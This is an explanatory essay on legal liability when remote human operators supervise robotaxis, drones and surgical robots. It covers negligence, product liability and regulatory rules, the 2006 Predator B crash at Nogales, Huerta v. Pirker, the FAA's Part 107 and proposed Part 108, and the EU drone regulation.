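# Legal Liability Between Remote Human Operators and Autonomous Systems

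## How remote operators work and how the law assigns responsibility

A remote operator is a person who controls, advises or supervises a machine from somewhere else, using cameras, sensors and a communications link. Pilots fly drones this way, office workers help robotaxis (driverless taxis) out of difficulties, and surgeons operate through robots from a console that may be in a different city from the patient. Many of these machines also act on their own much of the time. When one of them injures somebody, the cause may lie in a person's decision, the software, the picture the person saw or the delay on the link, and quite possibly in several of these. Courts and regulators must then decide whether responsibility lies with the operator, the operator's employer, the manufacturer or another company involved.

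Most of the relevant law predates autonomous systems and was developed for drivers, pilots and surgeons who were present and in direct control. It fits remote operators less well, and how much less depends on what they do.

### Three ways of working at a distance

The simplest arrangement is direct control, in which a person steers the machine and it responds after a short delay. A drone pilot uses control sticks while watching video from the aircraft. A surgeon moves two hand controllers, and the robot's instruments copy the movement inside the patient. Among robotaxi companies, Tesla has said that its remote staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that gathers seven US companies' answers to a Senate inquiry that began in February 2026.

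Other operators respond only when the system requests help. Waymo is the largest user of this arrangement among the robotaxi firms questioned, and its *Advice, not control* (2026) describes staff who do not watch the cars continuously. They answer specific requests from the driving software, which can use or reject their advice. Waymo had about 70 such people on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. In January 2026 one of its cars stopped for a bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a prompt asking whether it was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The same arrangement would include a delivery drone that hovers until a worker confirms that its landing spot is clear,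 or a surgical robot that plans a bone cut and waits for a distant surgeon's approval.

Finally, one person can supervise several machines and intervene when something looks wrong. A drone supervisor may watch a group of aircraft fly planned routes and can order any of them to land. Such work may soon grow in the United States because the proposed Part 108 rule could make flights beyond the operator's sight routine, as Badgi (2026) explains in *Beyond Line of Sight*. The rule was still under federal review on December 3, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis but have since loosened that ratio, according to Human Progress. A hypothetical surgical example is a single surgeon who watches on screens as several robots each close a wound, and who can stop any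 of them.

Researchers disagree about whether supervision should be its own category. Majstorovic, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles*, list remote monitoring separately, as watching with very limited power to intervene. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, include it in driving and assisting, arguing that monitoring well requires knowing what to look for and what to do about it. A separate category is useful at least for liability, because a supervisor can go wrong by doing nothing, while a worker who answers requests goes wrong by giving a bad answer. When a supervisor fails to act, an injured person must show that the supervisor had a duty to watch and that watching would have helped.

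A job title also doesn't show which kind of work a person does. Most of Waymo's remote staff only advise, but its US-based Event Response Team could also move a stopped vehicle, as The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports.

### The line between driving and assisting

The engineering body SAE International sets out the standard vocabulary for road vehicles in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Its basic concept is the dynamic driving task, the real-time work of driving in traffic. This comprises steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, classifying and responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others with lights or horn. It excludes choosing a destination or departure time. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can together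 perform the whole task on a sustained basis, even if only in certain places or weather. When a trip cannot or should not continue, the system or a person may bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop.

SAE distinguishes two kinds of remote work. A remote driver performs some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time and may overrule the automated driving system on steering and speed. A remote assistant gives the system information or advice when it cannot handle a situation, but the system continues to perform the entire driving task. In SAE's example, a car stops before an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed.

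SAE lists classifying objects as a driving subtask and defines a remote driver as someone who performs "part or all" of the driving task. Read literally, this definition makes the person who identified the bag a remote driver. SAE avoids this result by stipulating that the system counts as performing the complete task even when a human helps, and that a person who merely communicates driving-relevant conditions to it is not a remote driver. This keeps the categories distinct but leaves open how much the safety of a given manoeuvre depended on the human.

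*Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the industry's position, with some simplification: if the remote worker has no steering wheel, the computer must be driving and is responsible for safety. Koopman, who wrote the paper and specializes in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks it is better to ask whether the worker's decision can hurt someone. Shi and colleagues also reject the steering wheel test, but for a technical reason. They divide the vehicle's processing into sensing, planning and acting. They consider the human to be driving if the input goes straight to the controllers or actuators, and assisting if it enters at the sensing or planning stage. A worker who turned a wheel to show how he would treat a puzzling shadow would still be assisting if the software used that only as a hint about the shadow.

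This test is clearer than one based on the steering wheel, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant who marks an area as drivable can lead the system to ignore an object it had already detected. They add that if the advice takes the car outside the conditions it was designed for, the system cannot reliably avoid collisions and the assistant should watch continuously. Koopman cites a Waymo car that entered a junction on a red light in January 2024 after an incorrect remote command. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, but no injuries were reported.

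British standards-writers draw the line between remote assistance and remote driving differently. BSI (2023) excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance, and appears to classify such interventions as remote driving when they come from beyond line of sight. The distinction also affects a vehicle's automation level. The chair of the committee behind the SAE standard told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), an SAE magazine, that a driverless vehicle that needs a remote driver to get past an obstacle is Level 3 on SAE's scale of automation, while one that needs only instructions is Level 4.

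None of these definitions binds a court. SAE's standard is voluntary, and SAE International cautions that "driver" and "operator" may have different meanings in law. Legislatures, including California's, have adopted their own definitions. In an interview with Yoshida in *Robotaxi’s Million Dollar Question*, the attorney Susanna Gallun contrasts Alabama and Texas. Alabama treats a person who remotely operates a commercial vehicle as its operator under traffic and criminal law, as if that person were seated in the cab. In Texas the automated driving system is the operator, so claims against companies replace claims against a driver. In Gallun's view, the legal status of remote assistants remains unclear.

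### The grounds for a claim

Accident claims are ordinarily based on negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, as road users generally owe one another, and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable person in the same role would. The claimant must also prove that the breach caused the harm, which usually means that the harm was of a foreseeable kind and would not have happened without the breach. Finally, the claimant must have suffered actual damage, so a remote assistant's careless answer supports no claim if it hurts nobody. Remote work mostly complicates breach and causation. After centuries of practice, we know roughly what a reasonable coachman or motorist does, but there is very little to show what a reasonable remote assistant does with a blurred picture and a queue of waiting cars. The problem is worse for software because, as Gallun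 observes, courts have no stable idea of "reasonable automated driving".

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. It requires a wrong by the employee, so the employer is not liable under this doctrine if the worker acted reasonably on misleading information. The doctrine also does not usually cover independent contractors, which is a problem for claimants when a robotaxi company obtains its remote staff through another firm. In either case, the claimant can still sue the company for its own negligence, for example in training its staff badly or accepting a poor communications link.

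Under product liability, a manufacturer or seller is liable for harm caused by a defective product. The defect may be in how a single unit was made, in the design of all units, or in missing warnings and instructions. When a remotely assisted car hits someone, the natural claim is that its software was defective. For example, the software may have accepted an operator's approval without checking the age of the image it was based on. Koopman told Yoshida that proving such a defect requires reverse engineering the software, and that this is too expensive for such cases to be of much use to individual victims.

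Strict liability is liability without proof of fault. The claimant still has to prove causation and damage, but the defendant cannot avoid liability by showing that it took all reasonable care. Strict liability overlaps with product liability but is not the same, although people often use the terms interchangeably. American courts apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, but in many states a claim about design or warnings depends on what a reasonable manufacturer would have done, which is close to negligence. Some legal systems also impose strict liability on a vehicle's keeper, whether or not the vehicle has a defect.

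Several parties may be at fault. Suppose a court sets the damage at $1 million and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the operating company, 30 percent to the manufacturer and 10 percent to the injured pedestrian. Under the usual rule of comparative fault, the court subtracts the pedestrian's share, leaving $900,000. In some places, each company owes only its own portion. In others, the pedestrian can collect the full $900,000 from either company, which must then recover the other's share through a claim for contribution. If one company can't be made to pay because it is bankrupt or abroad, the pedestrian bears the loss under the first rule, and the other company bears it under the second.

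Indemnity is a promise, or sometimes a legal duty, to cover another party's liability. A staffing firm that supplies remote operators might agree to reimburse a robotaxi company for any claim arising from those operators' mistakes. The agreement determines which company ultimately pays, but it does not change an injured pedestrian's rights. The robotaxi company can recover only as much as the staffing firm's assets and insurance can cover.

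### Civil, regulatory and criminal answers

All of this is civil liability, in which an injured person sues for money and must show that the case is more likely true than not. Regulators can fine a company, suspend its permit or press for a recall, often before anyone has been harmed. In a criminal case, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, generally including a blameworthy state of mind such as recklessness, and a conviction may lead to prison.

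One event can therefore produce three different answers about responsibility, all of them correct. The Austin bus incident caused no crash, so there was no injured person to bring a lawsuit. But passing a stopped school bus violates Texas traffic law. The federal vehicle-safety regulator had already opened a defect inquiry into similar incidents, and Waymo had recalled software on 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB also opened an investigation to find the probable cause and recommend improvements, not to decide who must pay.

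Oklahoma makes the automated driving system responsible for breaking the rules of the road, but that rule does not by itself abolish a civil claim for a defective product or for negligent training and staffing. Koopman confuses traffic responsibility with civil liability when he relies on the rule to argue that there would be "literally nobody responsible" if a badly supervised assistant in Central America told a robotaxi in Oklahoma to proceed and it killed a pedestrian. He is more convincing about the worker, whom an American court might struggle to find, let alone punish.

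### Four conditions of meaningful oversight

Companies and legislators point to the human in the control room as a safeguard. That person needs information, time, skill and authority to prevent harm. Oversight is meaningful when all four are present and nominal when supervision exists on paper but at least one is missing.

Remote operators need enough information about the scene, the machine's state and the likely effect of each available command, and cameras do not supply all of it. Trainees learning to drive trains remotely picked up the basic skills quickly but had trouble judging distances and braking to a target, according to Europe's Rail's *D38.1 Training guidelines operational guidelines and instructions training material* (2026).

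Latency is the delay between an event at the machine and its display to the operator, or between a command and its effect. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car at 30 miles per hour covers about 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds, and the operator's reply must still travel back. May Mobility, another company in the Senate inquiry, reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and found no research or federal standard that sets a comparable limit for remote assistance. In addition to this delay, the operator needs time to understand a scene that he did not see develop.

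Skill comes from training and experience of the task. The industry is still setting out what that training should include. SAE International published its guidance on training and assessing assistants, *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors*, only in August 2026. Future Transport News notes in *Why every robotaxi needs a backseat driver* that there is no agreed global standard for licensing remote assistants.

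Authority is the real power to change what happens. A remote operator has no authority if the stop button does not work or, in practice, if the employer reprimands everyone who presses it.

These conditions overlap with a more philosophical list in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue there that an overseer is effective only with causal power, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Authority corresponds to causal power, information and skill contribute to epistemic access, and a shortage of time can undermine both. Self-control and intentions concern the person's state and motives. Someone with information, time, skill and authority may still stop paying attention, especially when watching a fleet of vehicles that rarely fail. Those four conditions are therefore necessary for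 good supervision but do not guarantee it, and each is a matter of degree.

They are not legal elements either, and Sterz and colleagues warn against equating their account of moral responsibility with the law's. But the same facts matter in law. If a worker could not have known that a picture was old, it is hard to call the worker careless, and much easier to ask why the employer or manufacturer provided such a picture.

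### One accident, several defendants

In a hypothetical case, a driverless robotaxi stops at dusk before a marked crossing because its software cannot classify a dark shape near the kerb. It sends a request to proceed to a remote assistant, who works abroad for a staffing firm. Network congestion has delayed the video by a second and a half, but nothing on the screen shows this. The assistant sees an empty crossing and a shadow, and approves the request. Meanwhile, a pedestrian has stepped off the kerb. At a normal walking pace, she is two metres from where the delayed video would place her. The car pulls away, hits her and breaks her leg.

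| Possible defendant | Ground | The pedestrian's argument | The probable reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistant | Negligence | A careful worker would have waited or asked for another view | The picture showed a clear crossing and gave no sign of delay |
| Staffing firm | Vicarious liability; its own negligence | Its employee was careless, or it trained and supervised that employee badly | The worker did nothing wrong, and the robotaxi company set the procedures |
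| Robotaxi company | Its own negligence; vicarious liability if it controlled the assistant's work | It relied on a link and a procedure that it knew could fail | The delay was exceptional, and the assistant was a contractor's employee |
| Developer of the automated driving system | Product liability | The software let an old approval outweigh what its sensors could detect | No reasonable design could have avoided the collision |
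| Maker of the remote workstation | Product liability | The screen should have displayed the age of the image | The buyer chose the settings and ignored the instructions |
| Network provider | Negligence | It failed to maintain a service on which safety depended | It owed the pedestrian no duty and never promised an uninterrupted link |

One company may occupy several rows, as when a robotaxi firm also develops the software. Any of the defendants might allege that the pedestrian shared the fault, perhaps because she crossed against a signal, and the companies' contracts might change which of them finally pays the damages. If the accident happened where the law makes the keeper of a vehicle strictly liable, she could recover from the keeper without proving that anybody was careless. A regulator could suspend the service over the unmarked delay and a prosecutor could decline to charge the assistant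 without the two decisions conflicting.

The claim against the developer is likely to be the most contested. All seven companies in the Senate inquiry gave assurances that their systems would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, so the pedestrian's lawyers would want to know why this system followed such advice. To find out, they would need the sensor data, the image exactly as the assistant saw it, and the time of each message. They would also need the assistant's name, and Koopman recommends that states require companies to keep auditable logs of who took part in each remote interaction.

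## The 2006 Predator B crash and the responsibility of drone pilots

Most of the evidence that those lawyers would want exists for one early drone crash. On April 25, 2006, a Predator B surveillance drone belonging to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) crashed in the desert near Nogales, Arizona. Equipment in the ground station had recorded the flight data, so investigators could time the main events to the second. This was the first unmanned aircraft accident that the NTSB investigated (NTSB, 2007).

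The drone had a wingspan of 66 feet and could weigh up to 10,000 pounds. It crashed within 100 yards of a house but injured nobody, so the main official judgment about responsibility came from the NTSB rather than a court.

### Two consoles and one lever

The pilot directly controlled the drone from a ground station at an army airfield in Sierra Vista. CBP owned the aircraft, but its manufacturer, General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, flew and maintained it under contract and employed the pilot. He sat at one of two nearly identical consoles, and a Border Patrol agent at the other worked the drone's camera. If the first console failed, the pilot could transfer control to the second.

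Each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on which console was controlling the aircraft (NTSB, *Brief of Accident*, 2007).

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console running the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve, so the engine can run | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
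| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

The camera operator's lever normally sat in the middle. A pilot who took over that console without moving the lever would cut off the engine's fuel. The only protection was a checklist that required the pilot to match the levers before the transfer and required a pilot in each seat.

The drone was due to take off at 17:00 that day, but the first console could not establish a link with it. A technician swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles on the advice of colleagues in California. Both consoles then worked, and the drone took off at 18:51.

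The accident pilot began his second turn at the controls at 03:00. Soon afterwards a screen on his console went blank, then came back with its data frozen. He told the agent that he needed the other console. At some point he also telephoned another pilot, his former instructor. He then switched control to the other console without using the checklist or matching the levers, and later told investigators that he had been in a hurry.

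The transfer took place at 03:32:57. A second later the data showed the lever in the stop position, and at 03:33:01 an engine-out warning appeared. The pilot noticed that the drone was losing height but did not know why. According to the technician, the pilot said that the second console had locked up too. The technician told him to start the drone's lost-link routine and switched off the equipment that carried the radio link. The drone was pre-programmed to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course until contact returned. Without engine power, it glided down until hills or the horizon blocked its signal, and it hit rising ground at about 03:50.

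### What the pilot could and could not see

The second console's main display did not show engine data, because a camera operator does not need it. After the engine stopped, the drone began shutting down equipment, including its satellite link, to save its battery. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, concludes that the display then probably went blank. A lower screen showed the engine warning among several others, in no order of importance. Every fault set off the same tone, and when the technician heard it, he or she thought the satellite link had failed.

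The NTSB's accident brief states that the pilot should have seen warnings about torque and exhaust temperature, while its letter states that he had no obvious indication of engine failure. Both can be true, since a warning on the screen may be hard to find at four in the morning with the aircraft sinking. Recorded data later showed that the second console was working normally. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the problem. He had about two minutes between the warning and the loss of all data.

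His training had not prepared him well for this. He had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, which has no condition lever, and only 27 on the Predator B, for which no simulator existed. His training record listed five uncompleted exercises, including handover procedures on the ground and in the air, and had no entry for switching between consoles. Of the four conditions of meaningful oversight, he clearly had authority, but he had too little skill before the switch and too little usable information after it.

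Air traffic controllers could see even less, because the drone's transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and height, was among the equipment that shut down. The pilot told controllers that he had lost the link, but not that the drone had dropped below the airspace reserved for it, and nobody declared an emergency.

### The official cause and the power to prevent the crash

The NTSB found that the probable causes were the pilot's failure to use the checklist, which led to the fuel cut-off and the loss of power, and the absence of a flight instructor from the ground station. The contributing factors it listed were the repeated, unresolved console lock-ups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures, and CBP's inadequate surveillance of the drone programme. An early report, based on preliminary NTSB information, had attributed the crash to "operator error".

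There is a good case against the pilot, who could have prevented the crash by moving one lever. The checklist was at the console, and he had time to make a telephone call. The autopilot had been holding the drone's height, speed and heading, so a frozen screen alone did not require him to act within seconds.

It is harder to blame the pilot for the instructor's absence. General Atomics had asked CBP to add the pilot to its list of approved pilots before the usual Air Force review was complete. A CBP official who was still in training agreed verbally, on condition that an instructor was physically present in the control station. On the night of the crash, the instructor was in a building across the ramp. When he came in, he saw that the controls were in the wrong position and said so, but by then the drone was out of contact. His reaction is good evidence that the condition would have worked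 if anyone had enforced it, but without enforcement the oversight was only nominal.

Other people could have acted much earlier. In July 2004, a Coast Guard crew flying a very similar General Atomics drone switched operating positions and accidentally cut its fuel, then restarted the engine. General Atomics therefore had nearly two years' warning that a transfer could stop an engine. After Nogales, a proposed design change would have blocked any transfer while the levers were set differently, without relying on the pilot's memory. The NTSB could not assess the change because CBP and General Atomics had not released the details.

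The lock-ups were also a known problem. A log in the station listed 16 since December 2005, and the NTSB's letter reports nine in the three months before the crash, including two on the day of the flight. CBP and General Atomics had come to treat them as routine and restarted the equipment without finding the cause. CBP was effectively its own regulator, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees civil aviation, has limited power over government flights. Yet the CBP staff who supervised General Atomics's maintenance lacked engineering and maintenance expertise.

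The NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) lists the board's 22 recommendations. Seventeen went to CBP, and only two of those concern pilot training. The others cover matters such as clearer warnings, repairs, backup pilots, recording conversations and lost-link routes. Another contractor had plotted those routes from a satellite website, and CBP had checked them on the same website. The five recommendations to the FAA deal with transponders, recordings, planning with controllers, emergency procedures and incident reports.

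In its first recommendation, the NTSB asked CBP to have the manufacturer change the system so that engines cannot shut down inadvertently, but it did not list the lever's design in the probable cause or the contributing factors. The stated cause accurately describes the last few minutes, but it is a poor guide to who could have made such a crash unlikely. The pilot could have prevented this crash, but General Atomics could have prevented all crashes of this type by changing the design, and CBP could have insisted on that change or kept the drone on the ground. People often blame the human nearest to an accident, as a later section discusses, though the NTSB did so only in part.

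A second crash strengthens the case against the designers. In August 2006, another civilian contractor accidentally turned off a Predator's engine in Nevada by pressing the wrong switch while retracting the landing gear. The U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released* attributes that crash to pilot error. The aircraft were not all the same model, but three accidental shutdowns in just over two years suggest that the engine was too easy to stop.

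Crews later believed that the design had improved. Concannon and Worrells surveyed 39 crew members of General Atomics drones for *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System* (2012). Thirty-four agreed that their aircraft had measures to prevent inadvertent shutdowns, but only 24 considered the audible warnings adequate. Most disagreed that modern knowledge of human performance had shaped the controls. Concannon worked for General Atomics, and the survey measured opinions, so it is weak evidence that the aircraft were safer, though the crews' complaints are more persuasive.

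If the drone had hit the house, its occupants would have had to prove the cause of the crash themselves. Federal law bars the NTSB's conclusions about probable cause from damages suits, although claimants can use the underlying facts. General Atomics would have been the obvious defendant because it employed the pilot, designed the console and handled maintenance. It might have argued that the government had approved the design, a defence that protects some federal contractors. Suing the government would have been harder, because the statute that permits negligence suits against the United States excludes the acts of contractors and many policy decisions. The occupants might therefore have recovered nothing for CBP's weak supervision.

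### Huerta v. Pirker

Nobody doubted that a ten-thousand-pound Predator was an aircraft, but until 2014 it was unclear whether the ordinary ban on careless flying applied to small private drones.

In October 2011, Raphael Pirker flew a Ritewing Zephyr, a small drone with a camera, around the University of Virginia. The FAA alleged that he was being paid for photographs and video, and that he flew at heights from 10 to 1,500 feet, through a tunnel with moving vehicles in it, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person, who had to dodge. It ordered him to pay $10,000 for operating an aircraft carelessly or recklessly so as to endanger life or property.

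An administrative law judge dismissed the penalty in March 2014. He considered the Zephyr a model aircraft, and he thought the FAA's earlier guidance had treated model aircraft as a separate class. If every flying object were an aircraft, he reasoned, the FAA could prosecute somebody for throwing a paper plane.

On appeal, the full NTSB disagreed, relying mainly on the plain words of the law in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014). The statute covers any contrivance "invented, used, or designed to navigate, or fly in, the air", and neither it nor the FAA's regulation requires a person on board. The Board rejected Pirker's argument that one "uses" an aircraft only by travelling in it, since people who buy drones for photography or fun also use them for flight. It also rejected the argument from the earlier guidance, which asked hobbyists to follow safety standards voluntarily but never exempted them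 from the ban on reckless flying.

The Board decided only that the ban on careless and reckless operation applied to Pirker's drone, and sent the case back for a hearing on whether he had broken it. That question was never resolved, because Pirker agreed in 2015 to pay $1,100 without admitting the allegations. Klingaman (2015), in *Drone Law*, reads the Board's ruling more broadly, to mean that all drone operators are subject to the FAA's regulations.

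The decision made the remote pilot answerable to the FAA, but the agency can also pursue a company, because federal rules define operating an aircraft to include authorising somebody else to use it. The FAA pursued the aerial photography firm SkyPan, for example, which agreed in 2017 to pay $200,000 over alleged unauthorised flights.

### Part 107 and the remote pilot in command

In 2016 the FAA issued rules for civil drones weighing less than 55 pounds, known as Part 107 (*Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2016). Every flight must have a remote pilot in command, who is "directly responsible" for the operation and has "final authority" over it (*Remote pilot in command*, 2016). Someone else may operate the controls, but the remote pilot in command must be able to direct the drone so that it complies with the rules.

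The same section requires the pilot to ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard if control is lost "for any reason". A failed link therefore does not automatically excuse the pilot, who should have planned for it, for example by keeping the drone away from crowds. This requirement is sensible for planning, but it assumes that the pilot can judge how the drone will fail. The preflight checks that Part 107 requires of the drone and its control links may reveal a cracked propeller or a weak signal, but they are unlikely to reveal a software fault.

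The line-of-sight rule is the main way of ensuring that the pilot is informed. CustomsMobile's *Visual line of sight aircraft operation* reproduces the rule, which requires the pilot to be able to see the drone throughout the flight with no aid except glasses or contact lenses. The pilot must be able to tell the drone's location, altitude, orientation and direction of travel. The pilot must also be able to watch for other aircraft and hazards, and to judge that the drone is not endangering anyone. A visual observer may do the watching, but the pilot must still be able to see the drone. Video from the drone is not enough, since a forward-facing camera does not show a helicopter approaching from the side.

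The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) also forbids anyone to act as remote pilot in command, handle the controls or serve as observer for more than one drone at once. These two rules match responsibility to what a person can reasonably see and attend to. They also prevent one pilot from supervising a fleet, unless the FAA permits it.

The FAA can often waive the line-of-sight rule. The *List of regulations subject to waiver* includes both that rule and the one-aircraft limit, and an applicant has to show that the flight can be safe under the waiver's conditions. The FAA may not waive line of sight for a drone that carries other people's goods for payment, so delivery companies have needed other approvals. The section on the pilot's responsibility is not on the list, so a pilot who has a waiver to watch several distant drones on a screen remains directly responsible for each of them. Each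 drone gets less of the pilot's attention, and the waiver's conditions have to make up for that. The proposed Part 108 would instead move much of the responsibility to a company.

### The drone over the Palisades fire

Peter Akemann's case shows how criminal law treats a pilot who lets his drone fly out of sight. On January 9, 2025, while a wildfire burned in Pacific Palisades, Los Angeles, he launched a DJI drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica. He wanted to see the damage and was worried about a friend's house. The FAA had banned drones near the fires. *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, 2025) reports that he flew at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of the drone. The drone struck a Super Scooper, a firefighting plane from Quebec with two people on board, and made a hole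 of about 3 by 6 inches in its left wing. The plane landed safely.

Akemann apparently did not know he had hit anything. ABC7's *Culver City man who crashed drone into Super Scooper gets 2 weeks* (2025) describes a letter to the court in which he wrote that the signal had failed and that he became concerned only when he heard about the collision on the news. His lawyer said he assumed the drone had run out of power or hit a tree. The prosecutor pointed out that he admitted the drone was his only after the FBI searched his home.

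Akemann pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of an unmanned aircraft, a federal misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison. In September 2025 the judge sentenced him to 14 days in prison, followed by 30 days of home detention. Prosecutors had asked for 30 days in prison and the defence for none. Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025) reports that the judge said the flight could have brought down the plane and that prison time was needed to deter others. Akemann also had to pay a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, and his plea agreement included 150 hours of community service.

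Neither Akemann nor the Nogales pilot understood what his aircraft was doing at the critical moment, but the reasons were very different. At Nogales the equipment failed and then gave the pilot confusing information. Akemann chose to send his drone out of sight towards low-flying aircraft. He could not have steered around a plane he could not see, but he could easily have decided not to fly. Since he was not flying for work, Part 107 may not have governed the flight, but US law on recreational drones also requires the drone to stay within visual line of sight.

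His lawyers tried to place some of the blame on the manufacturer. PetaPixel's *Drone Pilot Who Flew Into Firefighting Airplane Attempts to Avoid Prison* (2025) reports that they planned to cite his reliance on DJI's geofencing, software meant to keep drones out of restricted areas, which they alleged had failed. This was an argument for a lighter sentence, not a defence to the charge. Even if the geofence failed, that did not justify flying into a firefighting operation.

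Four days after the collision, DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with on-screen warnings. DJI (2025) said this was "placing control back in the hands of the drone operators", in line with the principle that the operator bears final responsibility. The collision did not prompt the change, which had begun in Europe a year earlier. But DJI's reasoning is troubling, because the law holds pilots responsible so that they will take care, and DJI used that responsibility to justify removing a barrier against careless pilots. NBC 7 reported that the update made it easier to enter no-fly zones, including the airspace over wildfires.

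### Very few civil judgments

American courts have published very few decisions about who must pay when a drone injures somebody. There appears to be no leading appellate case that divides fault between a remote pilot, an employer and a manufacturer, so lawyers have to reason from general negligence and product liability law, and from cases about ordinary aircraft.

Some disputes do reach the courts. Exponent's *How Can We Reconstruct a Drone Crash?*, an engineering consultancy's account of its own work, describes litigation after a man's drone crashed at his pool party and injured a child and her relative. The claims were that design defects had made the drone drift and descend, and that it should have had collision avoidance. Exponent investigated whether the drone had malfunctioned or the man had made a mistake. The cost of such investigations may be one reason why so few claims end in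 a judgment. Another is that criminal courts sometimes order compensation that victims would otherwise have to sue for. Akemann's restitution, for example, covered the repairs to the Super Scooper and the rent that Los Angeles County had paid for it while it was grounded.

In *Philadelphia Indemnity Insurance Co. v. Hollycal Production* (2018), a wedding guest alleged that a photography company's drone had hit her and blinded her in one eye. A federal court in California held that the drone was an aircraft, so the company's liability policy, which excluded injuries from aircraft, did not cover the claim. The broad definition of "aircraft" that helped the FAA penalise careless pilots can therefore leave their victims with nobody able to compensate them.

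### The European division of duties

European law gives the pilot and the organisation separate duties. Regulation (EU) 2019/947, which governs civil drone flights, defines a "UAS operator" as any person or company that operates one or more unmanned aircraft systems. The "remote pilot" is the individual responsible for conducting the flight safely, either by working the controls or, when the drone flies automatically, by monitoring its course and remaining able to intervene. A hobbyist is usually both, while in a business the operator is normally the company.

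The operator must set suitable procedures, choose a remote pilot for each flight and make sure the pilot is competent. For riskier flights that need authorisation, it must also keep the drone in a safe condition. The remote pilot must be fit to fly, check the drone and its surroundings, obey local airspace limits and stop the flight if it endangers people or other aircraft. On ordinary low-risk flights, the pilot must also keep the drone in sight. If an authorised drone flies so autonomously that no pilot can intervene, the operator must allocate the safety tasks and cannot simply name a pilot who has no control.

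The American and European rules differ in emphasis. Part 107 starts with a person who must ensure that the whole operation complies, while the European regulation assigns training and procedures to the party that can usually pay for them. The FAA can still penalise companies, and a European pilot can still be at fault. The European regulation leaves the question of who compensates a victim largely to national law. In Germany, for instance, the keeper of a drone is strictly liable for the injuries it causes.

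If a civil flight like the one at Nogales took place under the European rules, the pilot would still have to explain why he ignored the checklist. The operator would have to explain why it had assigned a pilot who had not finished his training and sent up a drone whose consoles kept freezing. Neither the pilot's duties nor the operator's would cover the lever itself, which would fall under design standards and product liability.

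## The US proposal to replace the drone pilot with a responsible company

The European regulation still provides for a remote pilot on most flights. Part 108, which the FAA proposed in August 2025, would eliminate that role on flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) and make the company flying the drone responsible for the safety of the flight instead.

The FAA has not issued a final rule. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the agency sent one to the White House's regulatory reviewers on July 10, 2026, and that they still had it on December 8, the day after Congress's deadline. The government has not published the text under review, so outsiders cannot tell what has changed since the proposal. The section on right of way between drones and crewed aircraft is the most likely to have changed, because the FAA asked for a second round of comments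 on it in January 2026.

### The company, the supervisor and the coordinator

Under the proposal, the "operator" is normally a company, and it would need one of two approvals. A permit would cover lower-risk flying with a limited fleet. A certificate would cover larger or faster aircraft and bigger fleets, and the FAA would examine the company more closely before granting it, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. With either approval, the company would need the FAA's consent to the area where it flies. It would also have to identify hazards there, ensure radio coverage and plan for a lost link.

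Under the proposed Part 108, the company would appoint an operations supervisor, who would have "final authority" over all its drone operations and be "directly responsible" for their safety and security. Part 107 uses almost the same words for the remote pilot in command, but that pilot can see the one drone being flown, while the supervisor may be responsible for a hundred drones and need not watch any of them.

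The flight coordinator oversees flights directly and intervenes if necessary, but sources differ on whether every flight would need one. The FAA's fact sheet lists the position as a requirement for companies with certificates. But DroneXL (2025), which reviewed the full proposal, found that a coordinator is required only if the manufacturer's operating instructions call for one, and the law firm Crowell & Moring also says that only some operations need one. On that reading, a manufacturer could persuade the FAA to accept a drone that flies with nobody monitoring it.

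Neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would need an FAA pilot or medical certificate, but both would have to pass a government security check. The company would decide whether a supervisor was qualified by training, experience or expertise.

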